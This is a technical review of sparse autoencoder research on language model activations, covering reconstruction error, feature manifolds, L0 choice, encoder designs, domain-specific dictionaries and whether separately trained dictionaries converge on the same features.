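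If the autoencoder introduces the nonlinear error, a better encoder might remove it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects latents step by step for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. One-step encoders therefore seem to account for little of the nonlinear error, at least with a fixed dictionary.

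They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the reconstructions of the components that feed into it (the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output). These explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the nonlinear error is calculated from it.

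They also suggested letting a small dense component bypass the sparse dictionary. Delisle and Tan later did this for only the dominant direction, removing it before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With 64 latents active, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% on the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B and two other models had been using about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct that one direction. The bypass avoids this waste, but most of the unexplained variance remains.

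*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the method of Engels and colleagues to dictionaries trained only on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text. These dictionaries left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the linearly predictable part contains features that a dictionary could learn if it had enough latents.

### Which measurements are comparable

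Published figures for what a dictionary leaves out often measure different things:

| Source | What is measured | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Variance of rescaled GPT-4 activations, fitted at C = 10⁻⁵ | 24% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Variance in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% |
| Engels and colleagues | Variance in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, fitted at a million latents | 22% |
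| Delisle and Tan | Variance outside the dominant direction, 64 latents active | 12–33% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Influence on the output that passes through error terms | 39% |

The last figure, which Shi and colleagues take from a 2025 report on tracing circuits, measures influence rather than variance. In that report, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders that had 10 million latents in total, then followed every path from the input to the output, weighted by its strength. Paths that avoided the error terms carried 61% of the influence when each transcoder could write to several layers, and 37% when each worked on a single layer. These two percentages are comparable with each other but not with the rest of the table.

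The clinical dictionaries and Gemma Scope are the closest match, because *Resurrecting the Salmon* used the same model as Engels and colleagues and divided the error in the same way. The figures from Engels and colleagues and from Delisle and Tan are also roughly comparable, because both come from dictionaries with about 60 active latents and the dominant direction hardly affects Gemma Scope's score. But the dictionaries differ in size and in the amount and type of training text. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B may be similar by coincidence, because the models, activation scaling and curve-fitting methods all differ.

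### How one continuous feature can take many latents

A dictionary can keep dividing a continuous feature, such as a circle, into smaller parts, which may use up latents that other features need. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) first trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point, since each axis needs one latent for its positive side and one for its negative side. But the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each active on a shorter arc, levelling off only after dozens.

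A dictionary for a whole network has to divide its latents among many features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss on that feature when it is present. Training then minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

while the nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

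One latent removes all the reconstruction error for a simple on-off feature, so a second doesn't help. A dictionary with N latents therefore does best by giving one to each of the N most common features. This agrees with the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues observed.

Now suppose every feature is continuous and its loss falls as a power of the number of latents, L(n) = n^(−β). Suppose also that frequencies fall with rank as pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)). One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about

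βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation this benefit is equal for all features, because otherwise moving a latent would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ = κ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

and κ is set by the dictionary size. The last feature to be discovered, with rank D, is the one that receives about one latent, so κ = D^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

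The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- **If β is greater than α**, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows roughly as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so the number of discovered features keeps pace with the dictionary.
- **If β is less than α**, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number. N is then proportional to D^γ, and the number of discovered features is

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

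With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 0.73. A dictionary with 1,000 times as many latents would discover only about 160 times as many features, and most of the new latents would describe common features in finer detail. This would not be apparent from the loss, which follows a power law in both cases, with exponent −α in the first and −β in the second.

A single continuous feature can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a network in which only the most common feature was continuous, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the continuous feature.

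The formula for the benefit of an extra latent shows how this happens. With β = 0.05, adding the hundred-millionth latent to the most common feature lowers the loss by as much as discovering an on-off feature 5 billion times rarer. With α = 0.5, that feature ranks about 3 millionth in frequency. Features below that rank don't get a latent yet, even though one would be enough to represent each.

### Whether real dictionaries have this problem

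Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true values of α and β. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often each was active. The frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Both readings assume that latents correspond one to one with features, which splitting and absorption make unlikely. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models' performance improves with size, gave values of 0.07 and 0.34.

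The value of β depends on a feature's shape. For points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and in higher dimensions the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. In these experiments, every point was the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder had probably learned a positive and a negative latent for each axis and gained nothing from more. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way.

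They consider this the strongest argument that real dictionaries avoid the problem, because earlier work found that circular features in language models vary in strength. If the argument holds, a dictionary of any size would represent a circle with about four latents.

Some indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many of their directions would have to be nearly parallel. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to the nearest other latent was above 0.97. In the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined further, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in InceptionV1, an image classifier, but they may have been duplicates.

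A later test on a language model is less reassuring. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only dictionaries that explained over 85% of the variance. It then measured how well a limited group of latents could reconstruct known continuous features, such as dates, colours and temperatures. The reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the feature occupies.

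The latents for years show what the extra latents did. In most dictionaries, some latents responded to a year's last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Several latents covered the same years. The paper calls this mixture of local and overlapping latents "dilution".

These dictionaries don't reach the compact solution that Michaud and colleagues found for artificial features of varying strength. But using more latents than necessary is a much less serious problem than using a number that keeps growing with dictionary size. The Llama-3.1-8B experiment used only two dictionary sizes, one twice the other, and its main result averages over features and designs. Estimating β would require counting the latents that cover the same feature across a much wider range of dictionary sizes.

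## How sparsity, architecture and training data change the result

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same layer of the same model, can contain very different latents because researchers also choose how many latents may be active at once, what kind of encoder to use and what text to run through the model. Each choice affects which features get a latent and how closely the latent matches its feature.

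### When too few latents are active

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the correct L0 is the average number of features that are really active, and that a dictionary trained with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a better reconstruction.

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, each with strength 1. Each occurs alone on 4% of inputs, and they occur together on 2%. The dictionary has a latent for each feature but may use only one latent per input. If both directions are right, the squared error is 0 when one feature is present and 1 when both are, an average of 0.02. Now tilt the first latent towards w₂ by an angle θ. With the best latent value on each input, the errors become

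first feature alone: sin²θ

both features: 1 − sin 2θ

A small tilt θ lowers the average error, because the first error grows as θ² while the second falls by about 2θ. The average is lowest, at 0.012, when θ is 22.5 degrees and the latent points along w₁ + 0.41w₂.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this. When L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. The result resembles hedging, except that here the dictionary has a latent for the second feature but L0 is too low to use it.

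They demonstrated the effect with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, two of them active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents recovered all five features when L0 was set to 2. When L0 was set to 1.8 and training started from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's.

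When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents came to include a negative amount of that feature's direction. This could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Adding such a latent's direction to an activation could push the model towards combinations that never appeared in its training. They suspect this is one reason why steering models with latents often gives disappointing results.

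### When too many are active

A high L0 removes the pressure to mix features, but it also allows wrong dictionaries that a lower L0 would rule out. For example, the earlier dictionary of u, v and w fails at an L0 of 1, but at an L0 of 2 it has the same reconstruction error as the true dictionary.

Setting L0 too low is more harmful than setting it too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried L0 values of 5, 11 and 18 in a larger toy model with 50 features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on average. An L0 of 11 gave the correct features. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected, and latents for common features were affected most.

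Starting with L0 too low can also cause errors that persist after it is corrected. When the researchers gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training, the autoencoder ended with the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong even after 5,000 further steps at 11. If the right L0 is uncertain, it is therefore better to start too high than too low.

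### Why a better reconstruction can come from a worse dictionary

Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at a given L0. The earlier tests of TopK and JumpReLU used this method.

In the 50-feature toy model, the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features, limited it to the same L0, and got an error of 4.88. At every L0 below the true value, a researcher relying on the plot would reject the correct dictionary for one that mixes features. The problem disappears once L0 is high enough, but nobody knows in advance how high that is for a language model.

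### Estimating the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that requires no labels. If many latents contain a little of the same features, their directions should resemble one another more. They therefore calculate

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of decoder directions

and look for the L0 at which c is lowest. In the toy model, this was at the true value of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders gave much the same curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

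The researchers then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared c with performance on more than 100 probing tasks. c had a clear minimum on the Llama model but was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 on layer 5 of the Gemma model. In both cases, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that point. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

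Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The absorption rates reported earlier for layer 12 of this model came from dictionaries with an L0 of 40 or 100. If the right L0 is roughly 200, part of the absorption in those dictionaries may come from the choice of L0 rather than the encoder.

The language model results are weaker evidence than the toy model results, because probing only indirectly measures whether latents match features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside any other available tests. It may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which have few labelled probing tasks.

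A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750, the pattern of projections onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents after training, while JumpReLU learns one for each. This may be why JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks at high L0.

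The best L0 probably also depends on dictionary size. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the dictionary is too small for all the features, an L0 of 25 worked well for most designs, although about 34 features are active at a time. A larger dictionary has latents for more of the active features, so it should need a higher L0. Experiments that hold L0 fixed while the dictionary grows may therefore disadvantage larger dictionaries.

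The best L0 also depends on the purpose. On the same benchmark, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Chanin found that the match in direction stayed high at high L0, but that for most designs F1 declined once L0 passed an optimum. Someone who wants accurate directions can therefore tolerate a higher L0 than someone who wants to use latents as detectors.

### The geometry each encoder assumes

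Even at a well-chosen L0, an encoder can separate only concepts whose activations are arranged in certain ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this through a latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active. A latent can detect a concept cleanly only if its receptive field can take the shape of the region the concept occupies.

A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Using either encoder therefore assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

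A TopK latent is active when its value is among the k largest, so the region of inputs where it is active depends on the other latents. These regions are pyramids that widen with distance from the centre of the data, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses k latents on every input, which builds in the assumption that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions.

For example, suppose three concepts lie along one direction from the centre, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent can pick out the nearest concept or the farthest, but not the middle one, because any flat boundary that includes it also includes a neighbour. TopK can't separate any of the three, because moving an activation farther along the direction multiplies every latent's reading by the same factor, so TopK selects the same latents.

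Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both assumptions. It assigns each latent a point in activation space and measures the distance from the activation to that point, so a latent's receptive field can enclose a cluster. The sparsemax function then turns the distances into latent values that add up to 1, most of them zero. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

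They compared the four encoders in increasingly realistic settings:

- **Clusters in a plane.** Some clusters were close to the centre, where no flat boundary could isolate them. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't. TopK did about equally well on both, though not especially well on either. SpaDE scored 1 on both.
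- **Clusters of different dimension.** Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. The other encoders used more latents for the larger clusters.
- **An artificial grammar.** Small transformers learned to predict sentences, and the concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1.
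- **Images.** On activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of image, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores, including a perfect score for French horns and petrol pumps.

These experiments support the claim that no encoder is neutral. They provide less support for SpaDE as a replacement because, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, the concepts in every experiment were mutually exclusive categories. SpaDE's latent values must add up to 1, so two features that are present together would have to share that total or have a separate latent for their combination. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE's latents may become too specialised, which would look much like feature splitting. It is unknown how many of a language model's features violate the assumptions of ReLU or TopK.

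Comparisons on trained models show smaller differences between encoders, or differences only in reconstruction. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) tested another sparsemax encoder on GPT-2 small. At every dictionary size, it had lower reconstruction error than the other designs and damaged the model's predictions less. Given the toy results on L0, though, its latents may not match features better. For vision models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that TopK reconstructed unfamiliar kinds of images well, but the choice of design made little difference to classification.

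### Training on one field

If the frequency rule depends on the dictionary's own training text, then training a dictionary of the same size only on text from one field should let it cover more of that field's concepts.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance exams, totaling roughly 50 million tokens. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B had from about 16,000 to a million latents. At every L0, they explained 15–20% more of the variance on medical text than Gemma Scope's dictionaries did, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions worsened its predictions less. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable.

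The medical dictionary's latents also looked more medical than Gemma Scope's. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and fractures of the femur, while the paper's examples from Gemma Scope on the same text include latents for the words "often" and "get". These are selected examples, and the medical dictionary also had latents for negation and conjunctions.

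Some of the gain probably has little to do with medicine. All the questions followed one standard format, chosen partly so that the dictionary would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. The interpretability test also used questions from the same collection as the training data. The paper overstates its result when it concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires. The medical dictionaries still left some variance unexplained, and nobody knows how many features medicine requires.

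The paper reports no test on general text, so it can't show what the specialisation cost. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this cost on Qwen-2.5-7B. They took a dictionary trained on general educational web pages, which explained 72% of the variance on such pages, and continued training it on a billion tokens from a single field:

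| Field | Variance explained in the field, before | After | Variance explained on general text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 84% | 45% |
| Russian text | 46% | 83% | 52% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 85% | 52% |

On general text, the retrained dictionaries explained less even though they used more latents, with L0 rising from 50 to between 66 and 95. A dictionary trained on one field from the start, like the medical ones, may well do at least as badly outside that field.

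Koriagin and colleagues avoided most of the loss by leaving the original dictionary unchanged and training a small second autoencoder on the original's errors in the new field. The second autoencoder had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. Adding its output to the original reconstruction raised the variance explained to 72% for chemistry, 73% for Russian and 77% for the debates, while the figure for general text barely changed. One new latent responded to hydrogen in chemical contexts, whereas the most similar latent in the original dictionary was about personal relationships.

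The second autoencoder explains less of the field than full retraining does. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could also reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. But it lets a general dictionary gain specialised latents without losing its existing ones.

The type of training text can matter as much as its subject. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon*, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while those trained on chat data did. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested dictionaries for GPT-2 small on words with several meanings. Those trained on the test's own kind of text had higher precision but lower recall than those trained on general text.

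### Whether benchmarks agree on the best design

No single dictionary design ranked first on every measure in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Matryoshka dictionaries were slightly worse than others on the usual measures, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, but much better at separating related concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the best configuration depends on the task, and chose not to combine the results into a single score.

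Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the measures. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. Scores for single-latent probing on 113 datasets barely changed, so a difference of 0.004 between two dictionaries would be meaningful. On the older version of the test, which uses five datasets, the difference would have to be at least 0.035. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted latents, it would have to be at least 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094.

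Chanin also checked whether the measures ranked dictionaries in the same order. Among four very different dictionaries (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka), the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in only one setting, it was 0.08. These figures are rough because each group had only four dictionaries.

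The second comparison is closer to what researchers do when they test a small improvement. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants three times. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance variation on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A small gain on such a measure from one training run is therefore very little evidence of an improvement.

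Artificial data give more stable scores, but the ranking depends on how the researchers design the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka was best at matching features and matching pursuit was best at reconstruction under nearly all the conditions tested, including different correlations and hierarchies. But when feature strengths varied more widely, the ordinary autoencoder with an L1 penalty matched feature directions best. With other training settings, Korznikov and colleagues had found TopK ahead on the same benchmark.

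The evidence for the effect of each choice is as follows:

| Choice | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 below the number of active features | Latents mix features that tend to occur together and subtract those that don't | A proof and toy models by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; worse probing below an L0 of about 200 in two language models |
| L0 above that number | Some latents mix features; recall rises and precision falls | Toy models by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* |
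| ReLU or JumpReLU encoder | A latent can't isolate a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest | Clusters, a small grammar and ten image classes, by Hindupur and colleagues; untested for features that occur together |
| TopK encoder | Concepts that need more than k dimensions come out poorly | The same experiments |
| Matryoshka training | Related concepts separate better, with poorer reconstruction | *SAEBench* and *SynthSAEBench*; Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite for recovery |
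| Text from one field only | More detail in that field, much less variance explained elsewhere | Medical dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon*; losses on general text measured by Koriagin and colleagues |
| A second autoencoder for one field | Adds specialised latents and keeps the general ones | Three fields and two language models, by Koriagin and colleagues |

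## Whether different dictionaries converge on the same features

Size, L0, encoder design and training text all affect what a dictionary contains, so no single dictionary is the definitive list of a network's features. Dictionaries may still all approach one list as they grow. If every activation is a sum of features from a fixed set, separate training runs should find the same directions, and larger dictionaries should keep what smaller ones found and add rarer features. If no such set exists, or if many other decompositions fit the activations about as well, there is little reason to expect separate runs to find the same directions.

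### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents had only 30% in common. They also found disagreement in other layers, in two other language models, on a second dataset and with several encoder designs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

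Later studies that build on this work count two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. That is too high to reach by chance, since in 4,096 dimensions the closest of 131,000 random directions to a given latent would typically have a similarity of about 0.07. But the cut-off is lenient. If one run has a latent along w₁ and another has one along (w₁ + w₂)/√2, an equal mixture of two perpendicular features, their similarity is 0.71 and they count as a match.

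Agreement is sometimes much higher than 30%. Leask and colleagues, for example, found matches for 94% of latents between two dictionaries of equal size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can achieve high consistency with the right training choices and should make it a priority, because otherwise they have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. They measure consistency by finding the best one-to-one pairing of latents between two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of the pairs. TopK dictionaries trained on language model activations scored 0.80.

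This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, because an average similarity does not determine how many latents pass the 0.7 cut-off. With an average of about 0.8, all the latents would pass if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but only a third would pass if a third of the pairs were identical and the rest fell just short of 0.7.

Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on the classical uniqueness theorems. They argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards the conditions these theorems require, because it fixes the number of active latents and minimises reconstruction error. In an artificial test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, TopK dictionaries scored 0.97 against the true features and ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.63. Agreement between seeds followed the same trend as accuracy, so they propose measuring it instead when the true features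 are unknown.

That test gave the dictionary exactly 16 latents and the correct k. With too few latents or too low an L0, agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that a dictionary is correct, because a dictionary that mixes features can have a lower loss than the correct one. Every seed may then converge on the same wrong directions. The test's ranking of the designs is also the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found on language models, where ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

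### Why the most important latents disagreed

In seven of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the latents that mattered most to the model were less consistent across runs than other latents, the opposite of what one would expect. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five models with the strongest effect, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

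They traced this to the dominant direction that massive activations create, here called v. A dictionary could give v one latent of its own. But for any direction q perpendicular to v, two latents do the job equally well:

v = 0.71 × (v + q)/√2 + 0.71 × (v − q)/√2

TopK doesn't penalize the size of latent values, so nothing in the loss favors the single latent unless the second one is needed elsewhere. Each run can end up with a different q. If q and q′ from two runs are perpendicular, the latents (v + q)/√2 and (v + q′)/√2 have a similarity of only 0.5 and don't match.

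The same arrangement makes these latents look important. Setting one of them to zero leaves the other's q component uncancelled, and this component is large because the activation along v is enormous. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a top latent's contribution perpendicular to v did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie by favoring the single latent, which needs a value of 1, over the two latents, whose values add up to 1.41. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised agreement among the top 50, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

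The latents that partly overlap with v make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they can't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a match. Some of the remaining disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because two runs can capture much the same information and divide it up differently. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual latents often fail to recur but that the subspaces they span mostly do.

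### A theory in which dictionaries converge

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this much disagreement is compatible with a single true set of features. Their postulate is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input x, the activation is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

The M columns of A are the feature directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists the feature values, of which none are negative and at most K are above zero. The directions must also satisfy

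|Av| ≥ γ|v|

for some fixed γ above zero and every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries. As in the classical theory, this prevents two different sparse descriptions from producing the same activation.

Their first theorem compares A with every dictionary that satisfies a similar condition and reproduces all activations exactly. None of these dictionaries can describe every input with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. A dictionary with M latents and at most K active must be A itself, apart from the order of its columns. The classical theorems covered only this last case.

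A small example shows where the factor of two comes from. Six features each point along the sum of a different pair of four perpendicular directions, and only one feature is active at a time. A dictionary of the four directions is smaller than the true dictionary of six features, but it uses two active latents to represent each feature instead of one.

The theorem also requires every set of K features to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Real concepts often don't meet this condition. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, describes each input with one latent, although the features need two. The theorem doesn't rule out this dictionary, because nothing is both blue and red, and a blue square always has the same strengths of "blue" and "square". The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries with more than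 M latents unless they use fewer than K at a time.

### Which features a small dictionary is guaranteed to find

The second theorem is about dictionaries that are too small for all the features and only approximate the activations. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and rank the features from most to least common. For a dictionary with m latents, let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features ranked below m. The dictionary recovers feature i if

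pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

A feature is safe if it is more common, by a constant factor, than all the features beyond the m-th combined. A feature is recovered if some latent's cosine similarity with it and the F1 score between their activity both exceed a chosen threshold. C depends on that threshold and on properties of the data, but not on m or M.

A dictionary that contains only the m most common features has an average error of at most about K·T(m), because it makes errors only when a missing feature is active. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, so the trained dictionary's error is also at most a constant times T(m). Getting feature i wrong would cause an error roughly proportional to pᵢ. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), that error would exceed the bound, so the trained dictionary must have got feature i right.

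The proof also assumes that the dictionary's L0 limit equals K, that feature strengths vary, and that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other.

If frequencies fall with rank as i^(−α), with α above 1, then T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(1−α). The condition becomes i^(−α) ≥ constant × m^(1−α), and solving for i gives

number of guaranteed features = constant × m^(1−1/α)

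With α = 2, the number of features a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows as the square root of its size. If C were 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents would be certain to recover the 64 most common features, and one of 131,072 would recover 362. If C were 100, the numbers would be 6 and 36. Larger dictionaries are guaranteed to recover more features, but fewer in proportion to their number of latents.

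The theorem's guarantee weakens further as α approaches 1, where the exponent falls to zero. Zipf's law corresponds to an α of about 1, and the latent frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope fell even more slowly. If features follow the same pattern as those latents, the theorem provides no guarantee.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, but in simulations they recovered a much larger share of the features than it guarantees. The simulations used 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. With the correct L0 and frequencies set by α = 1.6, about 94–96% of the latents at each size closely matched the activity of a latent in every larger dictionary.

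A third theorem extends the guarantee to parent and child features. In a large enough dictionary, one latent should have nearly the same activity as the parent, and each child should have a latent that nearly matches its activity. The theorem doesn't guarantee matching directions, because subtracting part of the parent's direction from the child's can be offset by raising the parent's value.

This result is compatible with Dorrell's theorem, under which no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when some other latent is, because the two rest on different assumptions. Dorrell considered an L1 penalty, which is lower when a dictionary merges parent and child on every input. Peng and colleagues fix the maximum number of active latents at a level high enough for both to be active. They also assume that the strengths of parent and child vary separately, which a single merged latent can't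 reproduce.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different text share the features that occur often in both, and that large dictionaries recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which convert a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings.

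For the first prediction, they matched latents one to one with a cut-off of 0.7 and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. For the Gemini model, they also trained second copies of three dictionaries with new seeds:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Matched in a second seed (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
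| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through five larger dictionary sizes. When the researchers compared the latents' activity instead of their directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

The other rows are less favorable. At 512 latents, nearly all the directions recur in a second run of the same size, but about two fifths have no match in at least one larger dictionary. One would expect this if those latents are mixtures of features that every small dictionary has to make. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half persist, even though a latent needs a match in only two larger dictionaries to count as persistent. Most of that shortfall already appears when comparing two dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds.

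Although the percentage of latents with a match in the second seed fell as the dictionaries grew, the number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose could cite the falling percentage as evidence against a fixed set of features, while Peng and colleagues could cite the rising number as evidence for one. The theory makes a more specific prediction, that the unstable latents should mostly be rare. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. This is good support for the theory, although rare latents would also be less stable simply because they have fewer training examples.

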